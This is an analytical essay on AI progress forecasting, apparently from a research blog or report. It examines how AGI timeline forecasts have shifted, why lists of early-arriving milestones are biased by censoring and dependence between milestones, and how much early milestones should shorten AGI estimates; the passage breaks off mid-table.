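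The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, more than four times as fast as Platt's law would predict, while the HLMI date moved two years earlier. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter because it counted the years remaining from each survey. It also warned that this figure was biased because it left out the question about occupations.

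### Why forecasters should not expect to change their dates

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but they should not be able to predict which way their dates will move on average. If they could, they should make that change now.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in either 2035 or 2055, with equal probability, so her average date is 2045. Next year researchers will give AI a difficult test. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing if AGI is coming in 2035, and a 20% chance if it is coming in 2055.

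If AI passes, she should raise her probability for 2035 to 80%. Her average date then becomes 0.8 × 2035 + 0.2 × 2055 = 2039, six years earlier than before the test. If AI fails, her average date becomes 2051, six years later than before. Before the test, she thinks the two results are equally likely, so her expected revision is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 6 = 0.

The same is true of any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent. For example, someone who knows that progress is accelerating should include the acceleration in today's forecast. In 2016, 65% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 11% said the opposite. Further acceleration of the same kind should not have surprised them.

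A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were slow to use information they already had. It doesn't prove this, because several surprises can shift forecasts in the same direction by chance. If each revision is equally likely to be earlier or later, three in a row will all be earlier one time in eight.

Such runs can be much more common when the possible revisions differ in size. For example, a forecaster might think AI progress has a 10% chance each year of hitting a serious obstacle. An obstacle would make his AGI date nine years later, and a year without one would make it one year earlier. His expected revision is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, yet he has a 73% chance (0.9³) of moving his date earlier three years in a row.

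The passage of time without AGI, by contrast, pushes forecasts later. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2037 and 40% in 2047 has an average date of 2039. If 2027 passes without AGI, the average becomes 2042, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. As long as AGI has not arrived, well-calibrated forecasters should on average move their dates slightly later, so a series of forecasts that keeps moving earlier is a little more surprising than the coin-flip calculation implies.

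This test also doesn't strictly apply to most published forecasts, because the rule is exact for probabilities and average dates, and most published dates are medians. A forecaster who gives 2055 a 55% chance and 2035 a 45% chance has a median of 2055. News can leave that median unchanged or move it to 2035, but can't make it later. Even a perfectly rational forecaster can therefore expect a median to move in one direction.

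### Applying the test to each series

All three revisions moved the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, by two, 12 and five years. Three revisions alone would be weak evidence of bias, especially since each survey had mostly new respondents, but the surveys' other answers make the case much stronger. In 2022, researchers gave future dates for poker and two other tasks that AI had already done. Anyone who knew this had a reason to expect earlier dates in the next survey. That reason applies most directly to the narrow tasks, though, because researchers who misjudge those can still be right about HLMI.

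The forecast date for automating every occupation moved later once and then earlier twice. It moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the largest change in the table, but only after a large move later. Forecasters' views seem to have been very unsettled, so their revisions are weak evidence about bias.

The forecast date for Metaculus's weaker AGI question moved 22 years earlier after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Forecasters then added back about 15 years for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason", and the date fell sharply again around April 2022. If forecasters were too slow to react, the date would keep moving in one direction, but this pattern looks more like overreaction followed by correction.

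In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date on Metaculus moved 16 months later. It had been less than two years away, so part of that change is normal as time passes without a system meeting the criteria. The question's rules may also have contributed, because one system has to pass every test and somebody has to run them all. In 2022, TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, was already more worried about whether any AI would take all the tests than about whether one could pass them. The later date does not necessarily mean that Metaculus users now expect AI to improve more slowly.

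**Cotra** made one large revision to her forecast for transformative AI, from 2052 to 2040, which is not enough to show a trend. Part of the change came from lowering her standard for what counted as transformative AI, so her expectations about AI itself moved by less than 12 years.

Superforecasters' probability of AGI by about 2050 seems to have doubled since 2022, but this too is a single comparison, between two different groups using different definitions of AGI. The tournament's organisers do not seem to have published a second AGI forecast by the same participants.

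Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it independently. But these methods are not very independent. The people who use them read the same papers, try the same AI systems and often know each other's forecasts. If they all overreacted to language models, every method would show the same shift. Sarma and colleagues also point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can check which methods work, and they note that some individual forecasters have moved their dates later.

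### What changed forecasters' minds

Metaculus users explained their large revision of April 2022 in comments that Alexander quotes. Google had just published a paper on PaLM, a language model that used much the same technique as GPT-3 but far more computing power. It performed better, as expected from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. One user concluded that progress no longer depended on theoretical breakthroughs, and that Google could improve its models just by adding more chips. The next month DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

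Another user admitted that the PaLM results had been predictable but said that they still removed uncertainty. This is reasonable, but it justifies a large revision only if the uncertainty was large. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2035 if the scaling laws hold and in 2065 if they fail. If she is 90% sure that they will hold, her average date is 2038, and confirmation moves it only three years earlier. If she is 50% sure, her average date is 2050, and confirmation moves it 15 years earlier. Users who made large changes in 2022 had either doubted the scaling laws a great deal or not thought about them enough.

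Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said that people often revise their forecasts around the time of an impressive result because the result makes them return to the question. When he updated his own Metaculus forecast for the first time in two years, his new date came mostly from building models. The timing of a revision can therefore make a news event look more important than it was.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the forecast on Metaculus's weaker question. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts reacted in almost the opposite way. Their HLMI date had moved only two years by the summer of 2022, soon after PaLM and Gato, but it moved 12 years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included both OpenAI releases. Metaculus users were probably following language model research more closely than the average AI researcher, who may work in a different area.

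Cotra gave the most detailed reasons, because her date came from an explicit model. She estimated how much computing power the human brain uses, and then how much more it would take to train an AI system of similar ability. A powerful enough computer would have cost trillions of dollars in 2020, but computers were getting cheaper and investors were spending more on AI, so she calculated when someone could afford one. Averaging over her assumptions, she put the chance of human-level AI by 2052 at 50%.

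Two years later she gave four reasons for moving her date forward to 2040. By Alexander's count, one and a half of them, less than half the list, amounted to language models being more impressive than she had expected. Another was her lower standard for transformative AI. The remaining one and a half were corrections to other parts of the model, such as its overestimate of the cost of computing in 2020. Alexander was disappointed that even an explicit model's forecast had changed so much in response to the news.

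His own dates have become earlier too. In 2023 he expected AI that could do anything people can do to arrive between 2033 and 2063. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This is a lower bar, which explains some of the difference. His main reason was that METR's measurements show AI completing longer and longer tasks. He did not expect employers to use such AI immediately, and gave a 50% chance that ten years or more would pass before AI did even half of those jobs.

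The best evidence of how individual forecasters' views changed after the surprises of 2025 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. These ratings are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the summer of 2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group (43%) thought it would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among experts, the share with this second view rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

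A forecaster can also accept that AI has improved faster than expected without changing their AGI forecast, because people disagree about what benchmark scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI illustrates this disagreement with Eli Lifland, whose median AGI date was at one point around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view may respond to a surprising benchmark result by expecting higher scores next year, while changing little else in their forecast.

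## What a list of early arrivals can and cannot show

People who argue for earlier AGI dates often cite milestones that AI reached sooner than forecast, such as champion-level Go and Olympiad gold. A list of achieved milestones leaves out those AI has not yet reached, so soon after forecasters made their predictions, almost everything on the list would be early even if they had been perfectly calibrated.

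### Early arrivals come first

Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 50% within ten and 80% within twenty, and these probabilities are exactly right. The table shows what a reviewer would find at each stage, with "early" and "late" measured against the ten-year median.

| Years since the forecast | Arrived early | Arrived late | Overdue and still missing |
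|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

After three years, ten milestones have arrived, all at least seven years before their median dates. None can be late yet, because no median date has passed. A reviewer who looked only at these counts might conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious. Even after ten years, every milestone that has arrived is early, and the 50 overdue ones appear only on the full list.

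The cause is censoring, meaning that a milestone that has not arrived has no arrival date to compare with the forecast. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events with different deadlines and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low when Lehmann scored only the events with known outcomes, and looked right only once every deadline had passed.

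Lehmann then examined 2,018 Metaculus questions with known outcomes in August 2024. For 35 of them, the event had happened but the deadline had not yet passed. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions were less than 2% of the sample, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for any given forecast. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

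The bias can also make forecasters look well calibrated when they expect AI to progress faster than it will, because their high probabilities may match the inflated frequency of arrivals.

Questions about the best score by a given date have the same problem, because a record can only rise. On hard programming problems, GPT-5.2 reached the score that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had forecast for 2030, but no result from 2025 could have shown that the forecast was too high. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted the date when AI would win Olympiad gold. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and the institute would probably have left it out of the 38 it scored. The tournament's forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores were for 2024, so they could turn out to be too high or too low.

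### Comparing arrivals with the expected number

A fairer test is to add up the probabilities forecasters gave each milestone of arriving by the review date and compare the total with the number that arrived. In the example, the expected number after three years is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so anything from about 4 to 16 arrivals would be unremarkable. Twenty arrivals would be strong evidence that the forecasters had been too cautious.

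Levermore used this test when he compared the ten tasks from the 2016 survey that he judged done with the nine or so that researchers had expected. He reached the expected number by grouping tasks with similar probabilities:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

The totals nearly match, but six of the ten completed tasks had median dates in 2026, more than three years after his review. A list of only the completed tasks would have made the researchers look too cautious.

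The researchers' 10% dates offer a second test. Once a milestone's 10% date has passed, we know whether it arrived before then, even if AI hasn't reached the milestone yet. By the summer of 2026, the 10% dates for 31 of the 32 tasks had passed. The exception was the Putnam contest, which had a 10% date of 2031, but AI has already reached that milestone.

Only the Putnam result clearly came before its 10% date, whereas a calibrated group of forecasters would expect about three results to do so. Two disputed cases, Atari games and rebuilding a scene from video, could bring the number to three. Three hard tasks with 10% dates in 2026, including publishable theorems, are also unsettled. Although the Putnam result was striking, the 2016 survey so far gives no sign of an unusual number of very early arrivals.

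#### The 2022 survey

There is a stronger case that the researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 were too cautious. Alexander found nine tasks early and none late, but no task could be late until the first median date had passed in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the researchers answered between 12 June and 3 August 2022, only about ten months before Alexander published his verdicts.

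AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the survey was taken, so they can't show that later progress was faster than expected. Without those three, 29 tasks remain, of which ChatGPT met five.

If each task had the same probability *p* of arriving before the review, independently of the others, the chance of five or more arrivals would be

1 − Σ C(29, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4,

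where C(29, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 29. With *p* at 10%, the expected number is 2.9, and the chance of five or more is about 0.16. Five arrivals would then be only a mild surprise.

But 10% is too high for such a short period, because at least four of the five tasks arrived before their 10% dates. In the 2016 survey, most 10% dates were two to five years away. If a task has a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and the monthly chance is constant, it has about a 3% chance of arriving within ten months. With *p* at 3%, the expected number of arrivals falls to 0.87 and the chance of five or more falls to 0.0016. If we also count the history essay, which Alexander accepted and Levermore did not, the chance of six or more is about 0.0002.

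### When one system meets several milestones

The figure of 0.0016 overstates the evidence because it counts the five tasks as separate surprises, when one system did them all. The four benchmark results in the 2022 tournament had the same problem.

Suppose ten of the 29 tasks depend on a good chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that a company releases one before the review. If it does, each of the ten tasks has a 60% chance of being met, but without the release none of them can be. Each of these tasks still has a 3% chance overall (5% × 60%), and the expected total for all 29 is still 0.87. But the chance of five or more arrivals is about 4.5%, nearly 30 times as high as before.

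The inputs are invented, but other plausible inputs would also give a probability well above 0.0016. The 2022 researchers still look too cautious about language tasks, but the evidence for this is closer to one fairly surprising event than to five.

Dependence leaves the expected number of arrivals unchanged but makes the actual number much more variable. If *n* milestones each have probability *p*, and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is

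n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

For the 100 milestones in the earlier example, a correlation of only 0.1 between milestones raises the standard deviation of the number of early arrivals from 3 to 9.9. Twenty early arrivals would be more than three standard deviations above the expected ten if the milestones were independent, but only about one with this correlation.

Epoch AI found that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlated closely with scores on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, and suggested that all five may reflect one underlying capability. Five forecasts of these scores therefore provide less evidence than five forecasts on unrelated subjects.

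Late milestones can have a common cause too. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running five kilometres all depend on better robots. If all three arrived late, the cause could be a single forecasting error about robotics.

### How cases get onto the list

#### Memorable results

People remember results that surprised them. Newspapers around the world covered AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, but few people now mention that AI beat poker professionals in 2019, the median date from the 2016 survey. A list of famous AI successes is therefore biased towards early arrivals. Sceptics' lists have the opposite bias, because they feature famous failures such as Simon's chess forecast and Musk's robotaxis. The two sides also tend to measure against different kinds of forecast, which widens the gap between them. Both lists leave out milestones that arrived on time, so forecasters look less accurate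 than they were.

The date of a review can introduce the same bias. Alexander says ChatGPT's success made him wonder how it compared with researchers' expectations. By his dating, someone who reviewed the 2022 answers that October would have found that AI had done none of the 29 remaining tasks. Reviewers who start after a surprising advance will tend to find early arrivals. Steinhardt's contest avoided this problem because he had set its annual review dates in advance.

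#### Benchmarks

Researchers build benchmarks for tasks that are easy to score, and companies then compete to raise the scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to improve results on it. RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, mostly contains well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A list of benchmark results therefore overrepresents the kinds of work on which AI improves fastest.

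Companies concentrating on a benchmark makes milestones look early only if forecasters fail to allow for it. Some of the AI Digest respondents expected companies to concentrate on SWE-bench, and the median forecast was too high. A milestone can also look late because nobody has much reason to work on it, as may be true of Angry Birds.

A tournament that Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing power, economic indicators and the number of papers published. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

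For each question, Prieto found where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters gave a 70% chance to a result below the actual one, for example, the outcome was at their 70th percentile. For unbiased forecasters, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread.

The pattern changed when he separated the questions by type. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could easily be chance. Anyone who looked only at benchmarks would have concluded that AI was ahead of forecasts, even though the full set of questions showed no bias in either direction.

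Some of the other measures, however, are poor indicators of AI progress. One concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of papers in a six-month period, which can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The result is a good reason to distrust a list made up only of benchmarks, but we can't use it to judge how fast AI was improving overall.

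Forecasters' errors on other subjects don't suggest that people generally expect too little to happen. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds that users of Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen.

#### Judges and respondents

The more generously someone judges whether a vaguely described milestone has been met, the earlier it seems to have arrived. Levermore's 90% interval runs from seven completed tasks, which would mean the 2016 researchers were somewhat too optimistic, to 15, which would mean they were much too cautious.

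Reviewers of the AI Impacts surveys also have to judge feasibility by public results, which makes milestones seem to arrive later than they did. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public".

The choice of forecasters also matters. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Optimists give earlier dates, so milestones are more likely to arrive later than forecast.

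### What an unbiased record needs

An unbiased record starts with questions, rules for judging them and a review date, all fixed before anyone knows the results. Forecasters give full probability distributions so a reviewer can calculate the expected number of arrivals by any date. The reviewer counts every outcome, including milestones that AI has not reached, and allows for dependence between outcomes.

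The need for full distributions is clearest when a forecast covers a long period. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the probabilities of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the Ridgecrest area, where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. Lehmann argues that nobody can score the forecast properly before 2038 without adding assumptions, because its probabilities cover the whole period. For example, if the risk is assumed to be the same every year, a 10% chance over 30 years implies about 4% over the first 11. If the Survey had given a probability for each year, a reviewer could have compared the forecast with actual earthquakes at any time.

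The table rates the main records on three of these requirements.

| Record | Questions fixed in advance? | Full distributions? | All outcomes counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, 2016 and 2022 | Yes, but several tasks are vague | Three points per person | Yes, all 32 tasks |
| Steinhardt's contest | Yes, with annual review dates | Yes | Yes, but only four benchmarks |
| 2022 tournament | Yes | Several percentiles on many questions | Only questions with answers so far |
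| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Yes | Several percentiles on many questions | Too early, as most questions run to 2030 or later |
| Metaculus tournament | Yes | Yes | 69 of 111 questions by June 2023 |
| AI Digest survey | Yes | A range from some respondents | All but one question |

None of the reviews of these records seems to have used a model of dependence to judge whether AI was ahead of forecasts.

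An important strength of the AI Impacts surveys is that the 2023 survey kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not AI had already done it, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains. Embarrassing failures such as Angry Birds therefore stayed on the list. But forecasts still varied greatly with the wording of the question. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among researchers asked for dates and 34 among those asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked for probabilities within one, five and ten years, instead of ten, 20 and 50, so a reviewer could start comparing expected and actual arrivals after a year.

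**Contests with fixed dates** are much less affected by censoring. Steinhardt asked what the best score would be on a given date instead of when AI would reach a given score. The first question can be answered on schedule whether progress is fast or slow. His contest comes closest to meeting the three requirements in the table, but four benchmarks are too few to represent AI progress as a whole. The Metaculus tournament covered more kinds of evidence, but some of it had little to do with AI.

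A forecasting question can become impossible to score even if it was fixed in advance. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the organisers could not score the question. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem on one question about the state of AI in 2030 by asking what share of its panel will choose each of several scenarios. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid-progress scenario. The institute will be able to count the votes exactly, but the result will depend on the panelists' opinions as well as on progress in AI.

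The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids censoring by making predictions that can be checked within about a year. It has graded 69 of them from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. It counts every miss, but it grades itself and scores the predictions only as hits, partial hits or misses. Being fully right 48% of the time would be good calibration for predictions made with 50% confidence and poor for those made with 80%.

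Organisers could measure how much milestones depend on each other by asking forecasters conditional questions. They could ask, for example, how likely AI is to be able to explain its moves in a computer game by 2030, and then ask again assuming that AI can answer factual questions better than an expert by 2028. If the second probability is much higher, a reviewer should not treat success on both tasks as two independent surprises.

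## Whether early milestones should shorten AGI timelines

Even if a complete record showed that people had expected AI milestones too late, it would take further steps to conclude that their AGI dates are too late as well. The argument is:

1. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would reach particular milestones.
2. Whatever caused those errors also affects their forecasts of AGI.
3. They have not yet corrected for it.
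4. Therefore their AGI dates are too late.

### Testing the premises

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament clearly underestimated AI milestones, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace about right. The argument for shortening AGI timelines is therefore much stronger against those superforecasters than against forecasters in general.

Whether the error extends to AGI depends on its cause. A forecaster who has missed several months of news can get next year's benchmark scores badly wrong, but catching up should move her AGI date by months, not decades. A forecaster who underestimates change in every field should correct all her forecasts, but the tournament's superforecasters didn't do this, since they expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. If they underestimated how much language models would improve, that error probably extends to AGI, at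 least for anyone who thinks language models could lead to it.

Hadshar offers a clue to how the superforecasters reached their views on AGI. She put their tournament forecasts of quantities such as spending on computing power into Ajeya Cotra's model, leaving Cotra's estimates of the computing power required unchanged. This gave about a 35% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. The tournament also asked directly about transformative AI, defined there as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070.

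These two figures measure different things, because developers could have enough computing power without causing such growth. But most of the superforecasters' doubts seem to have been about something other than computing power, so they could have raised their computing forecasts considerably and still given a late date for AGI.

Better evidence will come when the tournament's 2030 questions resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some are about labour force participation in OECD countries and software's share of the American economy. If the forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores also underestimate these wider changes, a shared cause for both errors will look more likely.

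Forecasters may also have already adjusted their AGI dates for the early milestones. If so, adjusting them again would count the same surprise twice. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave their AGI dates months after AI had won Olympiad gold. They may not have adjusted enough, though, because by 8 May METR's 80% time horizon had nearly reached the length they forecast for the end of the year.

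### A Bayesian example

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the field moves faster than she modelled. Each milestone has a 40% chance of arriving early if it does, and a 20% chance if her model is right. An early arrival is therefore twice as likely if the field is fast.

Her starting odds that the field is fast are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. One early arrival doubles them to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. Five independent early arrivals multiply the starting odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to 93%.

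Early milestones are weaker evidence of a fast field if a single system meets all five. Suppose such a system has a 40% chance of appearing early if the field is fast and 20% if not. Once it exists, it has a 90% chance of meeting each milestone in a fast field and 88% otherwise, because the hard part was building it. Its early appearance and five successes together multiply the odds that the field is fast by 2 × (0.9 / 0.88)⁵ = 2.24, which raises the probability from 30% to only 49%.

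Milestones that don't arrive early are also evidence. A milestone has a 60% chance of not arriving early if the field is fast and an 80% chance if it isn't, so each one that doesn't multiplies the odds that the field is fast by 0.75. The table also shows how her average AGI date changes if she expects AGI in 2038 in a fast field and in 2055 otherwise.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a fast field | Average AGI date |
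|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% | 2050 |
| One early arrival | 2 | 46% | 2047 |
| Five independent early arrivals | 32 | 93% | 2039 |
| Five early arrivals from one system | 2.24 | 49% | 2047 |
| Five early out of 15 independent milestones | 1.8 | 44% | 2048 |
| Five early out of 20 independent milestones | 0.43 | 15% | 2052 |

The same five early milestones can move her AGI date eleven years earlier or two years later, depending on how many other milestones she was watching. If readers see a list of the five but don't know how many milestones it was drawn from, they can't tell which row applies.

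### When the task was easier than people thought

An early milestone can also mean that the task was easier than people thought. Suppose the forecaster gives a task a 20% chance of being easy. An easy task has a 90% chance of being solved early whether or not the field is fast. A hard one has a 20% chance in a fast field and a 5% chance in a slow one. The overall chance of an early solution is 34% in a fast field and 22% in a slow one, so seeing one raises her probability that the field is fast from 30% to about 40%. If she later learns that the task was easy, her probability goes back to 30%, because easy tasks are equally likely to be solved early in either field.

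Success by a specialised system is evidence for this explanation. A system learning Go could play unlimited practice games, each with a clear winner, and few jobs have these advantages. One tournament team quoted by Hadshar accepted that AI had advanced faster than many experts predicted in particular fields, but added that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

A general system's early success is harder to explain by saying that the task was easy. If the system does five unrelated tasks early, all five must have been easy. If each task had a 20% chance of being easy and the tasks were independent, that would happen about one time in 3,000. The tasks may not be independent, because a system trained on text could exploit similar patterns in several language tests.

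Early milestones could be evidence for shorter AGI timelines even when specialised systems reached them. If people repeatedly overestimate how difficult tasks are, they may also be overestimating the remaining obstacles to AGI. But people have underestimated other tasks, such as chess and driving, so this argument supports earlier AGI dates only if the remaining obstacles are more like Go, whose difficulty people overestimated, than like driving.

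### The slowest component

AGI requires many abilities, and under a strict definition it can't arrive before the last of them. If AI matches people at mathematics in 2028, at programming in 2030 and at managing long projects in 2045, AGI will arrive in 2045. Reaching the mathematics milestone two years early wouldn't change that date.

When the dates are uncertain, one early success makes AGI by a given year a little more likely. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one arrives in 2026, the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or 41%. A new general method that raised all five probabilities to 90% would increase the chance to 59%, even before any of the abilities had arrived.

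Some forecasters accepted this objection in 2022. Several tournament teams thought that combining the four abilities in the "advanced AI" question would be much harder than achieving any one of them. One team cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, while the AI experts' median was 2046.

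Taken literally, the comparison means a field that spent five years on the first 90% would need 45 more years to finish at the same annual effort. If effort doubled every two years from the start, the field would need only about six more years. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. But computing power is only one kind of effort, and some tournament forecasters doubted that spending could keep growing so quickly.

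The definition of AGI matters as well. HLMI covers every task, so a single difficult one can delay it. The 2026 panel's definition covered only mainly non-physical occupations, so slow progress in robotics need not delay AGI. It also let AI fail on 10% of the tasks in each occupation, but AI had to meet that standard in every one of these occupations. Sarma and colleagues use a looser definition, under which AI must do most economically valuable work but could still fail badly at some jobs.

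#### Can general models improve everything at once?

One reply to the objection is that developers no longer build a separate system for each ability. A tournament team cited DeepMind's Gato, a single network that can do many kinds of tasks, though doing all of them as well as a skilled person is much harder.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Language models now do well in programming, mathematics and short-term forecasting, which few people would have grouped together ten years ago. They have also improved on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers help little. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%, but they are unsure whether these scores reflect better abstract reasoning or methods suited to this kind of puzzle.

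However, AI can still do expert work on one task and fail at another that seems no harder, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Sarma and colleagues still list unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning as weaknesses, although much of their evidence comes from 2024 models. General models have weakened the slowest-component objection, but nobody has shown that all the abilities AGI needs are improving together.

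#### Could AI speed up the remaining research?

If AI takes over much of AI research, it might help solve whatever problems remain. Sarma and colleagues describe a model of this process by Tom Davidson, who found that even partial automation can speed up progress considerably, because each improvement helps researchers make the next one.

The slowest component can limit research too. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so research is only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project takes 19 days and research is about five times as fast. The rest might consist of waiting for large experiments to finish or obtaining more chips.

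In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Technical workers METR surveyed that spring said AI had made them much faster. METR's latest experiment with programmers had found no clear effect on speed, though it probably understated the benefit.

Another difficulty, which Sarma and colleagues raise, is that companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace if AI research is getting harder. The companies have the best evidence about this, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to report.

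Forecasters disagree about the consequences of automation as well as the amount. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to find out where they disagreed most. The Forecasting Research Institute later designed a round of its larger panel around the idea that AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. In that round, the median expert underestimated progress on hard programming problems. Programming is a large part of AI research, so an early result in programming has more bearing on AGI dates than an early result in Go.

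### Slow reference classes

Generalists often compare AGI with one of three reference classes that suggest a late date.

#### General-purpose technologies

Electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. Before productivity rose, factories had to change their layout, workers had to learn new skills, and businesses had to invest in other equipment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect similar delays. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found that AI had almost no effect on the overall labour market up to early 2024.

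People who expect AI to spread faster point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company. They also argue that a sufficiently capable AI could help businesses adopt it, but no AI has yet been capable enough to test this fully.

This class is useful for forecasting when AI will change the economy, but much less useful for forecasting when a laboratory will build a system that could change it. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, but doesn't require employers to have adopted it. A forecaster who moves the panel's date to the 2060s because electricity spread slowly is therefore forecasting adoption rather than availability.

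#### Repeatedly delayed technologies

Driverless cars and nuclear fusion are the usual examples. People use this class because an impressive demonstration can leave most of the hard work undone, as it did with driverless cars.

But a technology joins this class only after it has been late, so we can't use the class to estimate how often new technologies are late. For that, we would also need to count technologies that arrived on time, which attract less attention. Late technologies can also still arrive, as driverless taxis now have in many American cities.

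#### Past optimism about AI

Some generalists compare today's AGI forecasts with earlier ones that failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in failed predictions. Forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. Tournament teams also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 were often too optimistic.

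These are good reasons to distrust a confident early date, but not to assume that AGI is far away. If forecasters always say 20 years, their forecasts contain little information, and AGI could come sooner or later than they say.

Today's AI developers also have far more money than earlier ones did. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s, received about $500 million over a decade to build a huge database of common-sense knowledge. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, about 600 times Cyc's total. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the current boom different from earlier ones. They also warn that the spending is not independent evidence that AGI will arrive early, because many of the companies investing also promote early dates, and each may be spending for fear of falling behind the others.

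### How the choice of class can decide the answer

Every case belongs to many classes, and the data don't determine which one a forecaster should use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. It arises even within the history of AI.

Laplace's rule, the simple baseline that Vasco Grilo compared with Metaculus forecasts, can be applied to an event that has not happened in *n* years of trying. It gives the event a chance of

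m / (n + m + 1)

of happening within the next *m* years. The chance that AGI arrives in the 14 years from 2026 to 2040 then depends on when we start counting.

| Start of the count | Years without AGI | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 16% |
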